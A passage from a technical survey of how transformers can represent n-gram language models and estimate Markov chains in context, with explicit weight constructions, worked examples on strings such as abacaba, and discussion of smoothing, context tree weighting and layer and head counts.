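| Current symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 |

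When the network reads the string abbaa, the current symbol at position 4 is a and the previous one is b, so a₀ = 1, b₀ = 0, a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 1. The neuron for ba gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The neurons for aa and bb get 0, and the neuron for ab gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output matrix therefore returns its third column, (−0.916, −0.511). Exponentiating these values gives 0.4 and 0.6, which already sum to 1, so the softmax's normalization leaves them unchanged.

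| Position | Current symbol | Previous symbol | Active neuron | P(a next) | P(b next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | a | ab | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | b | b | bb | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | a | b | ba | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | a | a | aa | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability that ab continues with baa is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096, exactly as in the trigram model.

With start and end symbols, the output matrix has three rows (a, b and end) and nine columns, two of which are never active because a start symbol cannot follow a letter.

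The probabilities are stored in a table in the output matrix, not in W_Q, W_K or W_V. Attention only retrieves the context needed to look them up. To store a different trigram model over the same alphabet, a builder therefore changes only the numbers in the output matrix.

### Trading heads for layers

The same n-gram model also fits into a transformer with n − 1 layers and one head per layer. Every head attends to the previous position. The first layer copies the previous symbol into a second slot. The second layer copies the contents of the previous position's second slot, which is the symbol from two positions back, into a third slot. Each further layer extends the history by one symbol. The current symbol is present from the start, so n − 2 copying steps are enough.

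Svete and Cotterell also fit the whole history into one head in one layer. The head gives the last n − 1 positions the same score and all earlier ones a lower score, so hard attention averages equally over the history. This average alone would lose the order of the symbols, so the embedding at position j multiplies the one-hot vector by 10^(−j), which records the order in the decimal digits. For a 5-gram model and the history abaa, the rescaled average is 0.1011 for a and 0.0100 for b. The digits of the first number show that a occurred first, third and fourth.

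A feed-forward network with n − 1 layers then reads the digits one by one. Multiplying 0.1011 by 10 gives 1.011, which is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. Multiplying 0.1011 by 100 and subtracting 10 to remove the known first digit gives 0.11, which is less than 1, so the second digit is 0, and so on. A ReLU network can compute the test "at least 1" exactly because numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 are never just below 1.

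This version needs an unusual scoring function and embeddings with one more decimal digit for every position in the string. Rajaraman and colleagues also encode the order of the history in one vector, using attention weights proportional to 3ⁱ. Their factors depend on lag instead of position, so the number of digits doesn't grow with the length of the string.

Since such different networks compute the same model, Svete and Cotterell conclude that the positions a transformer's heads attend to are not enough to tell whether it has learned an n-gram model.

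### Sparse and soft attention

Hard attention has no useful gradient, so Svete and Cotterell prove a second version of the theorem with *sparsemax*, which trained networks can use. Sparsemax replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the highest score leads every other by at least 1, its position gets all the weight. Scores of 0, −1, −1 and −2 become weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, where a softmax would give the first position only 0.53. If the lead is smaller, other positions get some of the weight, so scores of 0 and −0.5 become weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

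To guarantee a lead of 1 at every length, the proof stores positions as integers and scores each position by the negative of its distance from the target. The integers grow without limit, and the score requires an absolute value, which an ordinary dot product does not provide. The lag scores in the trigram example already have a lead of 1, so the same network works with sparsemax.

With softmax, heads of this kind leak weight of order i·e^(−c) at position i, as *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) works out for a logit scale c. But these heads fetch bits, so the feed-forward layer can round the leak away. In the trigram network, let s be the sum of a history's two bits and replace its neuron by

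2·ReLU(s − 1.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.75)

The result is exactly 1 if s is at least 1.75 and exactly 0 if s is at most 1.25, so it is correct as long as each head puts at least 7/8 of its weight on the right position. A relative bias that keeps falling with distance from the target lag ensures this at any length. A slope of 3 on both sides gives the target lag at least 90% of the weight, which makes the history code and the probabilities exact. Longer histories need a somewhat steeper slope because more small errors add up in s.

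So softmax attention alone doesn't rule out an exact match on strings of every length if the position bias keeps growing with distance and all stored probabilities are positive.

### Probabilities of zero

A softmax output is always positive, since e^x is positive for every real number x. But an n-gram model whose probabilities come from raw counts gives probability zero to every continuation that is missing from the corpus. For those continuations, the table would have to contain log 0, which is undefined.

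Svete and Cotterell allow minus infinity as an entry. If P(a) after aa is 0, the column for aa becomes (−∞, 0), and the softmax returns (0, 1). This requires the convention that 0 times −∞ is 0, because selecting another history's column multiplies the −∞ by zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns "not a number" for that product, which would spoil every prediction. A builder can use a large negative number instead. An entry of −20 gives a probability of about two in a billion, and −120 gives one so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

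Another solution is to change the output function. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) use sparsemax for the output as well in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Sparsemax leaves any list of probabilities unchanged, so the matrix can store them directly, including 0 and 1. This also helps with proofs, because 0.4 is a fraction, while its logarithm has infinitely many digits and can be stored exactly only with real numbers.

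In practice, n-gram models usually avoid zeros by smoothing the counts, which makes all the logarithms finite.

### The size of the table

The history code makes the network large because it has one entry, one neuron and one output column for each of the Sⁿ⁻¹ histories over S symbols. With two symbols, a 5-gram model has 16 histories and an 11-gram model has 1,024. A trigram model over 50,000 symbols has 2.5 billion histories, and each output column has 50,000 entries, so the output matrix holds 125 trillion numbers. The vectors that hold the fetched symbols grow only in proportion to n times S.

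A different network could not store arbitrary probabilities with far fewer parameters. In *Next-token prediction capacity*, Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove that a model whose output varies smoothly with its weights needs at least N(S − 1) parameters to fit any next-symbol distributions over S symbols for N contexts. In the trigram example, N = 4 and S = 2, so the minimum is 4, the number of probabilities that had to be chosen. They also prove that a one-layer transformer needs only a constant multiple of this minimum. In their transformer, a single head turns each context into a distinct number instead of fetching the symbols separately, and the feed-forward layer maps that number to the right distribution. A weighted average of the symbols can also produce these numbers without attention.

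Storing a single label per context takes far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves that about √N parameters are enough for N sequences, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 2.5 billion histories, √N is 50,000. Since N arbitrary labels contain at least N bits, each parameter has to store a great many bits. A deterministic rule like aab needs only a single label per context, the next symbol for each history.

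### How much of this needs attention

Each head in the main construction attends at a fixed lag, regardless of the symbols. A network that passed the last n − 1 symbols to the feed-forward layer would compute the same model. Svete and Cotterell note that earlier work linked n-gram models to convolutional networks, which read their input through a fixed window. The theorem gives a lower bound on what transformers can represent, and they expect the true capacity to be much larger.

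Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, confirm this for one type of hard attention, where each head picks a single position, taking the latest if there is a tie. They prove that these transformers represent exactly the models computed by counter-free deterministic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, updates its state after each symbol, and has one next-symbol distribution per state. "Counter-free" means that if the same block of symbols keeps repeating, the state eventually stops changing from one repetition to the next.

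An n-gram model is a counter-free automaton whose state is the last n − 1 symbols. Other counter-free automata can record whether a b has occurred at any earlier point, which no n-gram model can do. No counter-free automaton can track whether the number of b's is odd or even.

These transformers have no position encoding. Their mask hides the current position, so when all scores are equal, the tie rule selects the position just before it, creating a previous-token head. Softmax has no tie rule, so without position encodings, a fixed-precision softmax transformer can't represent the language of repeated aab, which requires looking at the previous symbol, although it can represent that of repeated ab.

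### Replacing the table with a function

A compact version has to compute the probabilities from the history instead of storing them separately. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* calls such models representation-based. A function h turns the history into a vector of moderate length, and a matrix E turns that vector into scores:

P(next symbol | history) = softmax(E · h(history))

The stored table is one extreme, where h gives every history its own entry. At the other extreme, h concatenates the one-hot vectors of the n − 1 symbols. This gives a log-linear model, equivalent to removing the neurons from the trigram network and connecting the fetched symbols directly to the output. The matrix has (n − 1)S columns, or 100,000 for a trigram model over 50,000 symbols.

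This saving limits which tables the weights can reproduce, because each symbol in the history now contributes to the scores independently of the others. In the example, the odds of a against b are 1/9 after aa, 7/3 after ab and 2/3 after ba. In a log-linear model, these three determine the odds after bb, which would have to be (7/3 × 2/3)/(1/9) = 14. That makes P(a) about 0.93 instead of 0.8. Adding a neuron that lowers the score of a by 1.25 after bb corrects this. The example saves no space, because three free numbers and one correction are as many numbers as the table had. A large table can be stored compactly this way only if it needs few corrections.

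Dense embeddings reduce the number of entries further. If each of the 50,000 symbols has a vector of 16 numbers and h concatenates two of these vectors, the embeddings and the matrix together have 2.4 million entries. The two symbols still contribute independently. A neural n-gram model removes this restriction by putting a feed-forward network between the embeddings and E. All these versions rely on some regularity in the table, such as similar histories having similar continuations. Transformers also learn n-gram models with such regularity much better than arbitrary ones.

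Some recent language models use explicit n-gram tables again. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that uses the last few tokens to look up trained vectors. A table with a row for every token sequence would be too large, so a fixed arithmetic function, called a hash, assigns each sequence to a row that many others share. Engram uses several hash functions, each with its own table, because two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all of them. Two tables of a million rows each give a trillion possible pairs of rows, enough to tell 2.5 billion histories apart, with only two million vectors to train.

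Engram retrieves vectors instead of final probabilities, and the rest of the network determines how they affect the output. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two blocks, each with a gate that reduces the retrieved contribution when it doesn't fit the context. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with hashed n-gram vectors and a similar gate.

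## Estimating a Markov chain by counting within the sequence

An in-context estimator has no stored table, so it must find where the current history occurred earlier in the sequence and count the symbols that came next. A head can do this by attending equally to those symbols, which averages their one-hot vectors.

Let n(x) be the number of times the symbol x has followed the last k symbols of the sequence, and let N be the total of these counts. The conditional k-gram is then

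P̂ₖ(x) = n(x) / N

For abacaba and k = 1, the counts after a are 0 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c.

### Why the best estimate adds one to each count

Three observations are weak evidence that a never follows a. The smoothed count from earlier corrects for this. It is the best estimate if the transition probabilities are drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set (p_a, p_b, p_c) that sums to 1 equally likely.

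A given set produces the observed b, c, b with probability p_b² p_c. The prediction with the lowest expected log loss is the average of p_b over all sets, where each set counts in proportion to how well it explains the data:

P(b) = ∫ p_b · p_b² p_c dp / ∫ p_b² p_c dp

For counts n(x), each integral has a closed form, the product of the factorials n(x)! divided by (N + S − 1)!. The numerator is 3! · 1!/6! = 1/120 and the denominator is 2! · 1!/5! = 1/60, so P(b) is 1/2. In general, the extra factor p_x multiplies the integral by (n(x) + 1)/(N + S), which is the add-one formula, or Laplace smoothing.

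The same argument works for any order k, because each of the Sᵏ histories has its own independently drawn probabilities. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* covers other Dirichlet priors, for which the best estimate adds a constant α other than 1 to each count. With α = 1/2, the estimates after abacaba are 0.111, 0.556 and 0.333. The paper also covers a prior under which histories with the same recent symbols have similar continuations. Counts for one history then carry information about others, so plain add-one smoothing is not optimal even if k is known.

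### Order 1 in two layers

To estimate what follows the symbol *a*, a head must find positions whose previous symbol is *a*. The key at each position depends only on that position's vector, so a first layer must copy the previous symbol into the vector. The second layer then compares this copied symbol with the current symbol.

Rajaraman and colleagues do this with vectors of length 3S + 2. For three symbols, that makes 11 slots:

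| Slots | Contents | Filled by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 1 | Embedding |
| 2 | 1 at the start token, 0 elsewhere | Embedding |
| 3–5 | Current symbol, one-hot | Embedding |
| 6–8 | Previous symbol, one-hot | Layer 1 |
| 9–11 | Estimated probabilities | Layer 2 |

Slot 2 differs from its use in the published version, which has no start token and sets both slots 1 and 2 to 1, although it needs only one. Without a start token, the first position would copy its own symbol, so in abacaba the network would count a transition from a to a that never happened, and the estimates would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The start token's symbol slots are all zero, so the first position copies zeros and matches nothing.

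Here are all the nonzero weights. An entry (6, 3) carries slot 3 of the input to slot 6 of the output.

| Matrix | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|
| Layer 1, W_Q | (1, 1) = a large constant |
| Layer 1, W_K | (1, 1) = 1; lag vectors subtract 1 at every lag except 1 |
| Layer 1, W_V | (6, 3) = (7, 4) = (8, 5) = 1 |
| Layer 2, W_Q | (3, 3) = (4, 4) = (5, 5) = c; (1, 1) = 1 |
| Layer 2, W_K | (3, 6) = (4, 7) = (5, 8) = 1; (1, 2) = u |
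| Layer 2, W_V | (9, 3) = (10, 4) = (11, 5) = 1; (9, 2) = (10, 2) = (11, 2) = 1/3 |
| Output | Copies slots 9–11 |

Layer 1 is a previous-token head. In layer 2, the query contains the current symbol and each key contains the symbol before its own position, so their dot product is c if the two symbols match and 0 if they don't. The start token's score is u, and setting u to −100 makes its attention weight negligible.

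Take abacaba with c = 5, and suppose that layer 1 copies exactly. At position 7, the second head sees this:

| Position | Symbol | Previous symbol | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | b | a | 5 | 0.330 |
| 3 | a | b | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | c | a | 5 | 0.330 |
| 5 | a | c | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | b | a | 5 | 0.330 |
| 7 | a | b | 0 | 0.002 |

Adding up the weights for each symbol gives about 0.661 for b, 0.330 for c and 0.009 for a. As the parameter c grows, these totals approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

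The less often the current symbol has occurred, the larger c has to be. With N matches and M mismatches, the mismatches take a share M/(M + N·e^c) of the weight. In a sequence of 1,000 symbols with 333 matches, that share is only 1.3% at c = 5, and it doesn't grow with length as long as matches stay equally common. With a single match, the share is 87% at the same c, and reducing it to 1% requires c = 11.5, so rare histories determine the logit scale.

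If the current symbol has never occurred before, as in abac, every position scores 0. The conditional 1-gram is undefined here, but the head returns the overall symbol frequencies, which are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c.

### Smoothing with a start token

Rajaraman and colleagues build only the unsmoothed estimate. The start token can add the smoothing without another layer. Its value in layer 2 is already the uniform distribution, so we only need to choose its score u.

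Before normalisation, each match has weight e^c and the start token has weight e^u, which its value vector divides equally among the S symbols. For add-one smoothing, each symbol's share of the start token must be worth exactly one match:

e^u / S = e^c,  so u = c + ln S

The start token then acts as S extra observations, one of each symbol. In the limit of large c, the head returns (n(x) + 1)/(N + S). In abacaba, the start token gets half the weight and each of the three matches gets a sixth:

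| Symbol | From matches | From the start token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| b | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| c | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.333 |

At c = 5, with u = 5 + ln 3 ≈ 6.1, the totals are 0.170, 0.498 and 0.332. Setting u to c + ln(αS) adds α instead of 1. For a symbol that has never occurred, the estimate is now close to uniform, as the Bayesian formula requires.

The smoothing requires one number in W_K and three in W_V. *Learning Source Structure* cites work showing that a single layer of Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of attending to earlier positions, can also implement the same formula.

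### Order k with k heads

For longer histories, Rajaraman and colleagues put k heads in the first layer. Head h copies the symbol at lag h, so each position holds its own symbol and the k symbols before it. Each vector needs (k + 1)S slots for these symbols, S for the estimate, one constant slot, and k slots that let each head read its own part of a shared set of lag vectors. The total is (k + 2)S + k + 1, or 15 for k = 2 and three symbols, and a start flag adds one more.

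In layer 2, the query contains the last k symbols of the sequence and the key at position j contains the k symbols before j. Their dot product counts how many agree:

sᵢⱼ = c · (number of lags h from 1 to k at which xⱼ₋ₕ = xᵢ₋ₕ₊₁)

The score reaches its maximum of kc only when all k symbols match. This makes the second layer an induction head of order k, which attends most to positions whose preceding k symbols match the last k symbols of the sequence.

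For k = 2, the context is ba, the last two letters of abacaba. The only earlier ba comes just before the c at position 4, so the conditional 2-gram gives the letter c a probability of 1. With the parameter c = 5, position 4 scores 10. Positions 2 and 6 score 5 because they follow an a but not ba, and the rest score 0. The head returns 0.987 for the letter c, 0.013 for b and 0.0002 for a.

A position that matches only the older of the two symbols scores as high as one that matches only the newer. At a low logit scale, the head therefore gives some weight to positions that match only the older symbol.

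A single occurrence of ba provides little evidence, so the estimates need smoothing. The start token's score u must now exceed the score of a complete match, so u is kc + ln S, and the estimates become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The sequence also needs k tokens of padding at the front, only one of which should carry the start flag.

The number of heads does not have to grow with k. Rajaraman and colleagues also give deeper constructions with one head per layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) shows that two layers can represent induction heads of any order.

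### Comparing orders

So far the builder has had to know k. The estimate misses real dependence if k is too small, and if k is too large, each history occurs too few times to give a reliable estimate. In 1,536 symbols drawn evenly from an alphabet of three, a history of one symbol occurs about 512 times and a history of five symbols about 6 times.

The Bayesian solution is to compute the smoothed estimate for every candidate order and average the results, weighting each order by its probability given the sequence:

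P(x | sequence) = Σₛ P(order s | sequence) · P(x | sequence, order s)

A comparison of orders 0 and 1 on abacaba shows how the weights arise. Given the first a, the probability of the other six symbols under each order is the product of the add-one estimates for each symbol. Under order 1, the symbols after a are b, c and b, which contribute 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/30. The symbols after b are a and a, which contribute 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6, and the symbol after c is a, which contributes 1/3. The product is 1/540. Under order 0, which ignores the previous symbol, the product is 1/1,680.

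Order 1 therefore explains the sequence 3.1 times as well. If both orders were equally likely beforehand, order 1 now has probability 0.757:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (weight 0.243) | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Order 1 (weight 0.757) | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Average | 0.234 | 0.459 | 0.306 |

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, use this formula to explain why transformers trained on a mixture of orders prefer the simpler one when it is sufficient. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities happen to ignore the two older symbols, so fit alone can never favour order 1. For a long sequence of length T, however, the log-probability under order s is approximately

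(log-likelihood of the best-fitting order-s chain) − ½ Sˢ(S − 1) ln T

The penalty grows with the number of free probabilities. For three symbols and T = 300, it is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3, so order 3 must improve the fit by more than 137 to be chosen. On data from an order-1 chain, the 48 extra parameters fit noise and improve the fit by only about 24 on average. On data from an order-3 chain, the improvement grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with ln T, so order 3 eventually scores better.

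In the experiments, a transformer trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 matched the order-1 frequencies on order-1 sequences and the order-3 frequencies on order-3 sequences. A transformer trained only on order 3 used order-3 frequencies even on order-1 sequences. The formula predicts this because order 1 was not among the candidates during training.

Deora and colleagues' construction covers only part of this calculation. Predicting the next symbol requires one row of the transition table, but judging how well an order fits the whole sequence requires every row. They therefore use one head in the first layer and S heads in the second, one for each possible previous symbol. The head for b uses the same query whatever the current symbol is, so it always attends to the positions that follow a b. Together, the S heads return all S² transition frequencies. For order s, the second layer needs Sˢ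 heads, or 27 for three symbols and order 3.

The vectors have length 3S. The embedding stores the current symbol twice, and layer 1 adds the previous symbol to the second copy. Layer 2 computes its keys by subtracting the first copy from the second, which leaves the previous symbol.

The proof constructs the table of frequencies, but not the weights on the orders or the average. The weights can't be computed from the frequencies alone because they depend on the counts, which are lost when averaging turns them into frequencies. Doubling a sequence's length while keeping the same frequencies makes the evidence for or against an order about twice as strong, but leaves the table unchanged.

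### Context tree weighting

In a *variable-order* Markov chain, the number of past symbols that affect the next-symbol probabilities can also vary within one sequence. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning…*, give an example with the contexts b, c, aa, ba and ca. The last symbol alone determines the probabilities unless it is a, in which case the symbol before it matters too. This chain has five next-symbol distributions, while a full order-2 chain on the same three symbols has nine.

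The contexts form a tree whose root is the empty history, and each branch extends the history by one older symbol. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) requires every node to have either all possible children or none, so that exactly one context applies at each step. A tree of depth 5 over three symbols can have as few as 11 contexts, while the full order-5 chain has 243. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) traces these models to work by Jorma Rissanen in the 1980s.

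When the tree is unknown, the Bayesian estimate averages over all possible trees. There are about 6 × 10²⁵ trees of depth at most 5 over three symbols, too many to list. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, gets the exact average from a short recursion. Let E(s) be the probability of the symbols that followed context s, computed as a product of smoothed estimates as above. Let λ be the prior probability that the tree stops at a node, and D the maximum depth. Then

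M(s) = E(s) at depth D, and otherwise M(s) = λE(s) + (1 − λ) · Πq M(qs)

Here qs is the context s with the symbol q added in front. At each node, M(s) is a weighted average of two cases, one where s is long enough and one where the history must be longer. At the root, M is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all trees.

In this form, the algorithm has to run once for every candidate next symbol. Zhou and colleagues rewrite the prediction as a single weighted average of the smoothed estimates P_l for histories of length 0 to D:

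P(x) = ω₀P₀(x) + ω₁P₁(x) + … + ω_D P_D(x)

The weight ω_l is the probability that the context that applies is exactly the last l symbols. For D = 1, λ = 1/2 and add-one smoothing, the weighted average is the one computed above for abacaba, with weight 0.243 on order 0 and 0.757 on order 1. Each ratio ω_l/ω_{l−1} depends on E for the histories of length l and l−1, and on M for the *siblings* of the longer history, which differ from it only in their oldest symbol.

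Their transformer has D + 2 layers:

| Layer | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Copy the last D symbols |
| 2 | D + 1 | For each history length, average the symbols that followed and the symbols that came before |
| 3 to D + 2 | S each | Move up one level of the tree and compute one ratio of weights |

Layer 2 also recovers the counts. The averages of preceding symbols give the share of matches for a shorter history that also match a longer one. In abacaba, 3 of the 7 positions have a as their previous symbol, and 2 of those 3 contain b. Multiplying these shares by the sequence length, which comes from the position encoding, gives 7 × 3/7 × 2/3 = 2, the number of times b has followed a. A feed-forward layer then turns the counts into smoothed estimates and values of log E.

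The remaining D layers carry out the recursion, in which each depth depends on the result from the previous one. Each position holds evidence only for its own history, so to find M for a sibling context, a head attends to an earlier position that ended in that context and copies its value. These layers need one head for each possible oldest symbol, so they have S heads.

The formulas implement context tree weighting exactly, as the paper says, but a network with finite weights can only approximate them, because attention has to be infinitely sharp and the feed-forward layers only approximate logarithms and products. The printed matrices also fetch slightly outdated values. For example, in the sequence abacaba, the latest position that ends in b is position 6. The evidence stored there includes one transition out of b, but by position 7 there have been two. Storing, at each position, the evidence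 for the context that ended one step earlier could fix this.

A two-layer network could also do the whole calculation if it had one head for every possible context. Zhou and colleagues reject this design because the number of heads grows as Sᴰ. With three symbols (S = 3) and a depth of 5 (D = 5), there are 364 contexts of all lengths, and a realistic vocabulary would have far too many.

The D + 2 layers are sufficient for good predictions but don't seem to be necessary. For three symbols and D = 5, the construction has seven layers, yet trained transformers with only two predicted nearly as well as context tree weighting, and the benefit of adding layers levelled off at about four. A single layer did little better than predicting from overall symbol frequencies. To see how two layers could be enough, Zhou and colleagues fixed the first two attention layers by construction and trained only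 the feed-forward layer and the output after them. This network performed about as well as an ordinary trained two-layer transformer, but did worse when they withheld the count information. So a feed-forward layer can apparently learn good approximations of ω without going through the tree level by level.

Networks with attention alone did considerably worse. Matching and averaging are enough to estimate a chain of fixed order, but the weights on different history lengths are a nonlinear function of the counts.

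### Inferring which lags matter

A context tree can ignore old symbols but can't skip over recent ones. The *mixture transition model*, which the statistician Adrian Raftery introduced in 1985, can. At each step, it picks a lag g at random with probability λ_g and draws the next symbol from the row of a transition matrix π that belongs to the symbol at that lag:

P(xₜ₊₁ = x) = λ₁π(xₜ, x) + λ₂π(xₜ₋₁, x) + … + λₘπ(xₜ₋ₘ₊₁, x)

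For three symbols and five lags, this takes 10 free parameters, while a full order-5 chain takes 486.

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) keep π the same for all sequences and draw new lag weights λ for each one. Their network therefore stores π in its weights and estimates λ from the sequence. The best estimate is the average of λ given the data, which has no closed form, so they approximate it with one step of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that keeps the lag weights positive and summing to 1.

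The step starts by assuming that all lags are equally likely. For each past symbol, it computes the probability that lag g produced it, called the responsibility of that lag:

γₜ(g) = π(xₜ₋g, xₜ) / Σₕ π(xₜ₋ₕ, xₜ)

It then averages the responsibilities over the sequence, multiplies the averages by a constant β, and applies a softmax to get the estimated lag weights.

Three layers with one head each carry this out. In layer 1, the attention score of an earlier position is the logarithm of the probability, according to π, that its symbol leads to the current one. A lag bias excludes every lag outside 1 to m. The softmax exponentiates and normalises these scores, so the attention weights are exactly the responsibilities. Each lag has a one-hot value vector, which writes its responsibility into a separate slot. Layer 2 averages these slots over all positions with a full history. In layer 3, the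 query contains the averages, and each lag's vector selects the average for that lag. The softmax of these scores gives the estimated λ, so the head returns the recent symbols weighted by these estimates. The output matrix contains π and turns this mixture into a prediction.

The paper's final formula uses a symbol one position too early in the sequence, but the scores in the proof are correct and assign lag 1 to the newest symbol.

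A small example has two symbols and two lags, and π gives a probability of 0.9 to repeating the chosen symbol. In ababab, every symbol from the third on equals the one two steps back and differs from the one before it, so the responsibilities are always 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2. D’Angelo and Flammarion show that a step size of 1/(m + 1) agrees with the Bayesian average to first order when there is little evidence. With that step size, β is 8/3 in this example. The softmax of 0.27 and 2.4 gives lag 2 a weight of 0.894, and the network predicts a with probability 0.815. The exact Bayesian values are 0.813 and 0.75, so even after four informative symbols the single step makes both somewhat too high.

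On long sequences, the network is underconfident instead. Layer 2 averages the responsibilities rather than adding them, so a longer sequence makes the averages more reliable but doesn't sharpen the softmax. If ababab… continued forever with the same β, the network's weight on lag 2 would stay at 0.894, while the Bayesian weight would approach 1. A larger β reduces this error but makes the estimate on short sequences more overconfident.

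Further steps of mirror descent close much of this gap. In experiments, trained five-layer transformers predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but nobody has written down weights that carry out more than one step.

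## How many heads, layers and bits a long history needs

The two-layer network described above needs k heads in its first layer to match histories of k symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues use one head per layer, with either a number of layers that grows with k or three layers for any k. Ekbote and colleagues reduce the three layers to two. The number of heads and the length of the vectors in their network also don't depend on k, but the precision of the numbers does.

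### Doubling the window

One head per layer is enough if each head copies everything that an earlier position has collected so far, instead of only its symbol. In layer 1, each position copies the symbol at lag 1 and then holds two symbols. In layer 2, it copies both symbols from the position at lag 2, and in layer 3 all four from the position at lag 4. Position 7 of abacaba collects the whole sequence in three layers:

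| Layer | Lag | Position 7 now holds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | a |
| 1 | 1 | ba |
| 2 | 2 | caba |
| 3 | 4 | abacaba |

To match histories of length k, a position needs its own symbol and the k symbols before it. Collecting them takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ copying layers, and one more layer compares the histories as before. For k = 100, this makes eight layers with one head each, compared with 101 heads in total for the two-layer network. No feed-forward layers are necessary.

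Rajaraman and colleagues give the total depth as ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉, which seems to leave out the comparing layer. For k = 1 the formula gives one layer, but their own network for that case has two.

A builder can also mix the two designs. A layer with H heads can fetch H earlier windows at once, making the window H + 1 times as long. For k = 100, ten heads in layer 1 and nine in layer 2 give a window of 11 × 10 = 110 symbols, so three layers are enough.

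None of these designs shortens the vectors, because each position still stores k + 1 one-hot symbols in separate slots. With 50,000 symbols and k = 100, each vector has more than 5 million entries.

### Packing the history into one vector

The alternative is to store the order of the symbols in the size of the numbers, using the head described earlier whose attention weights triple with each step back, up to lag k. For k = 2, the older symbol gets weight 3/4 and the newer one 1/4. With an alphabet of a and b, the four possible histories (older symbol first) have these codes:

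aa = (1, 0),  ab = (0.75, 0.25),  ba = (0.25, 0.75),  bb = (0, 1)

Weights that double with each step also give every history its own code, because the binary digits of each entry show where that symbol occurred. Rajaraman and colleagues use doubling to explain the idea and tripling in the full proof. Tripling leaves more room for error because the oldest symbol always has more than two thirds of the total weight. With doubling, its share falls towards one half as k grows.

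The codes are compact but hard to compare. Suppose the sequence ends in ab, and the second attention layer scores earlier positions by the dot product of the codes:

| History before the earlier position | Dot product with the code for ab | After scaling both codes to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| ab | 0.625 | 1 |
| ba | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.316 |

Without scaling, the wrong history aa scores higher than the true match, because a dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Once every code is scaled to length 1, the dot product of two codes is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 only if they point the same way. The codes of two different histories never point the same way, because the entries of every code sum to 1 before scaling.

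Layer normalisation can do the scaling if the network stores each code next to its negative, which keeps the mean at zero. For the code (0.75, 0.25), the four stored numbers have a standard deviation of 0.559. Dividing by it turns the first two entries into (1.342, 0.447), and dividing again by √2 gives (0.949, 0.316), which has length 1. For a code with S entries, the second divisor is √S.

Ordinary layer normalisation would not do this, because it acts on the whole residual stream, including the one-hot symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues drop the normalisation before the attention layer and move the other to after the feed-forward layer, which first extracts the code, so that normalisation rescales only the code. They say the result also holds for the usual arrangement, but write out the proof only for theirs.

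### Three layers, then two

The comparison needs two codes at each position. The query uses u, the code of the last k symbols including the current one, and the key uses v, the code of the k symbols before the current one. An earlier position matches if its v equals the current position's u.

In the three-layer network of Rajaraman and colleagues, layer 1 computes u, layer 2 computes v and layer 3 compares them. Each layer has one head, and the vectors have 6S + 3 entries, whatever k is. Since v is the previous position's u, a previous-token head would also work for layer 2.

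Ekbote and colleagues point out that two heads in layer 1 can compute u and v side by side, which saves a layer at the cost of a head. Their main result saves both. A single head computes v, and the feed-forward part then rebuilds u from it. The oldest symbol has to drop out, the others have to move back one step, and the current symbol has to join them:

u = 3v + e_new/C − (3ᵏ/C)·e_old,  where C = 1 + 3 + … + 3ᵏ⁻¹

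Here e_new is the one-hot vector of the current symbol and e_old that of the symbol at lag k. Take k = 2, so that C = 4, and let the last three symbols be a, b, a:

| Step | Entry for a | Entry for b |
|---|---|---|
| v, the code for ab | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Multiply by 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Add 1/4 for the new a | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Subtract 9/4 for the old a | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The result is the code for ba, as it should be. (The printed formula multiplies v by 3/C instead of 3, which would make the entry for a negative.)

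The current symbol is already in the residual stream, but the network still has to identify the oldest one. It can do this because the tripled weights give the oldest symbol more weight than all the newer ones combined. For k = 2, subtracting 0.25 from each entry of (0.75, 0.25) leaves (0.5, 0). If both previous symbols were a, the same subtraction turns (1, 0) into (0.75, −0.25). A ReLU then sets negative entries to 0, so only the oldest symbol's entry is positive, and normalisation raises it to 1.

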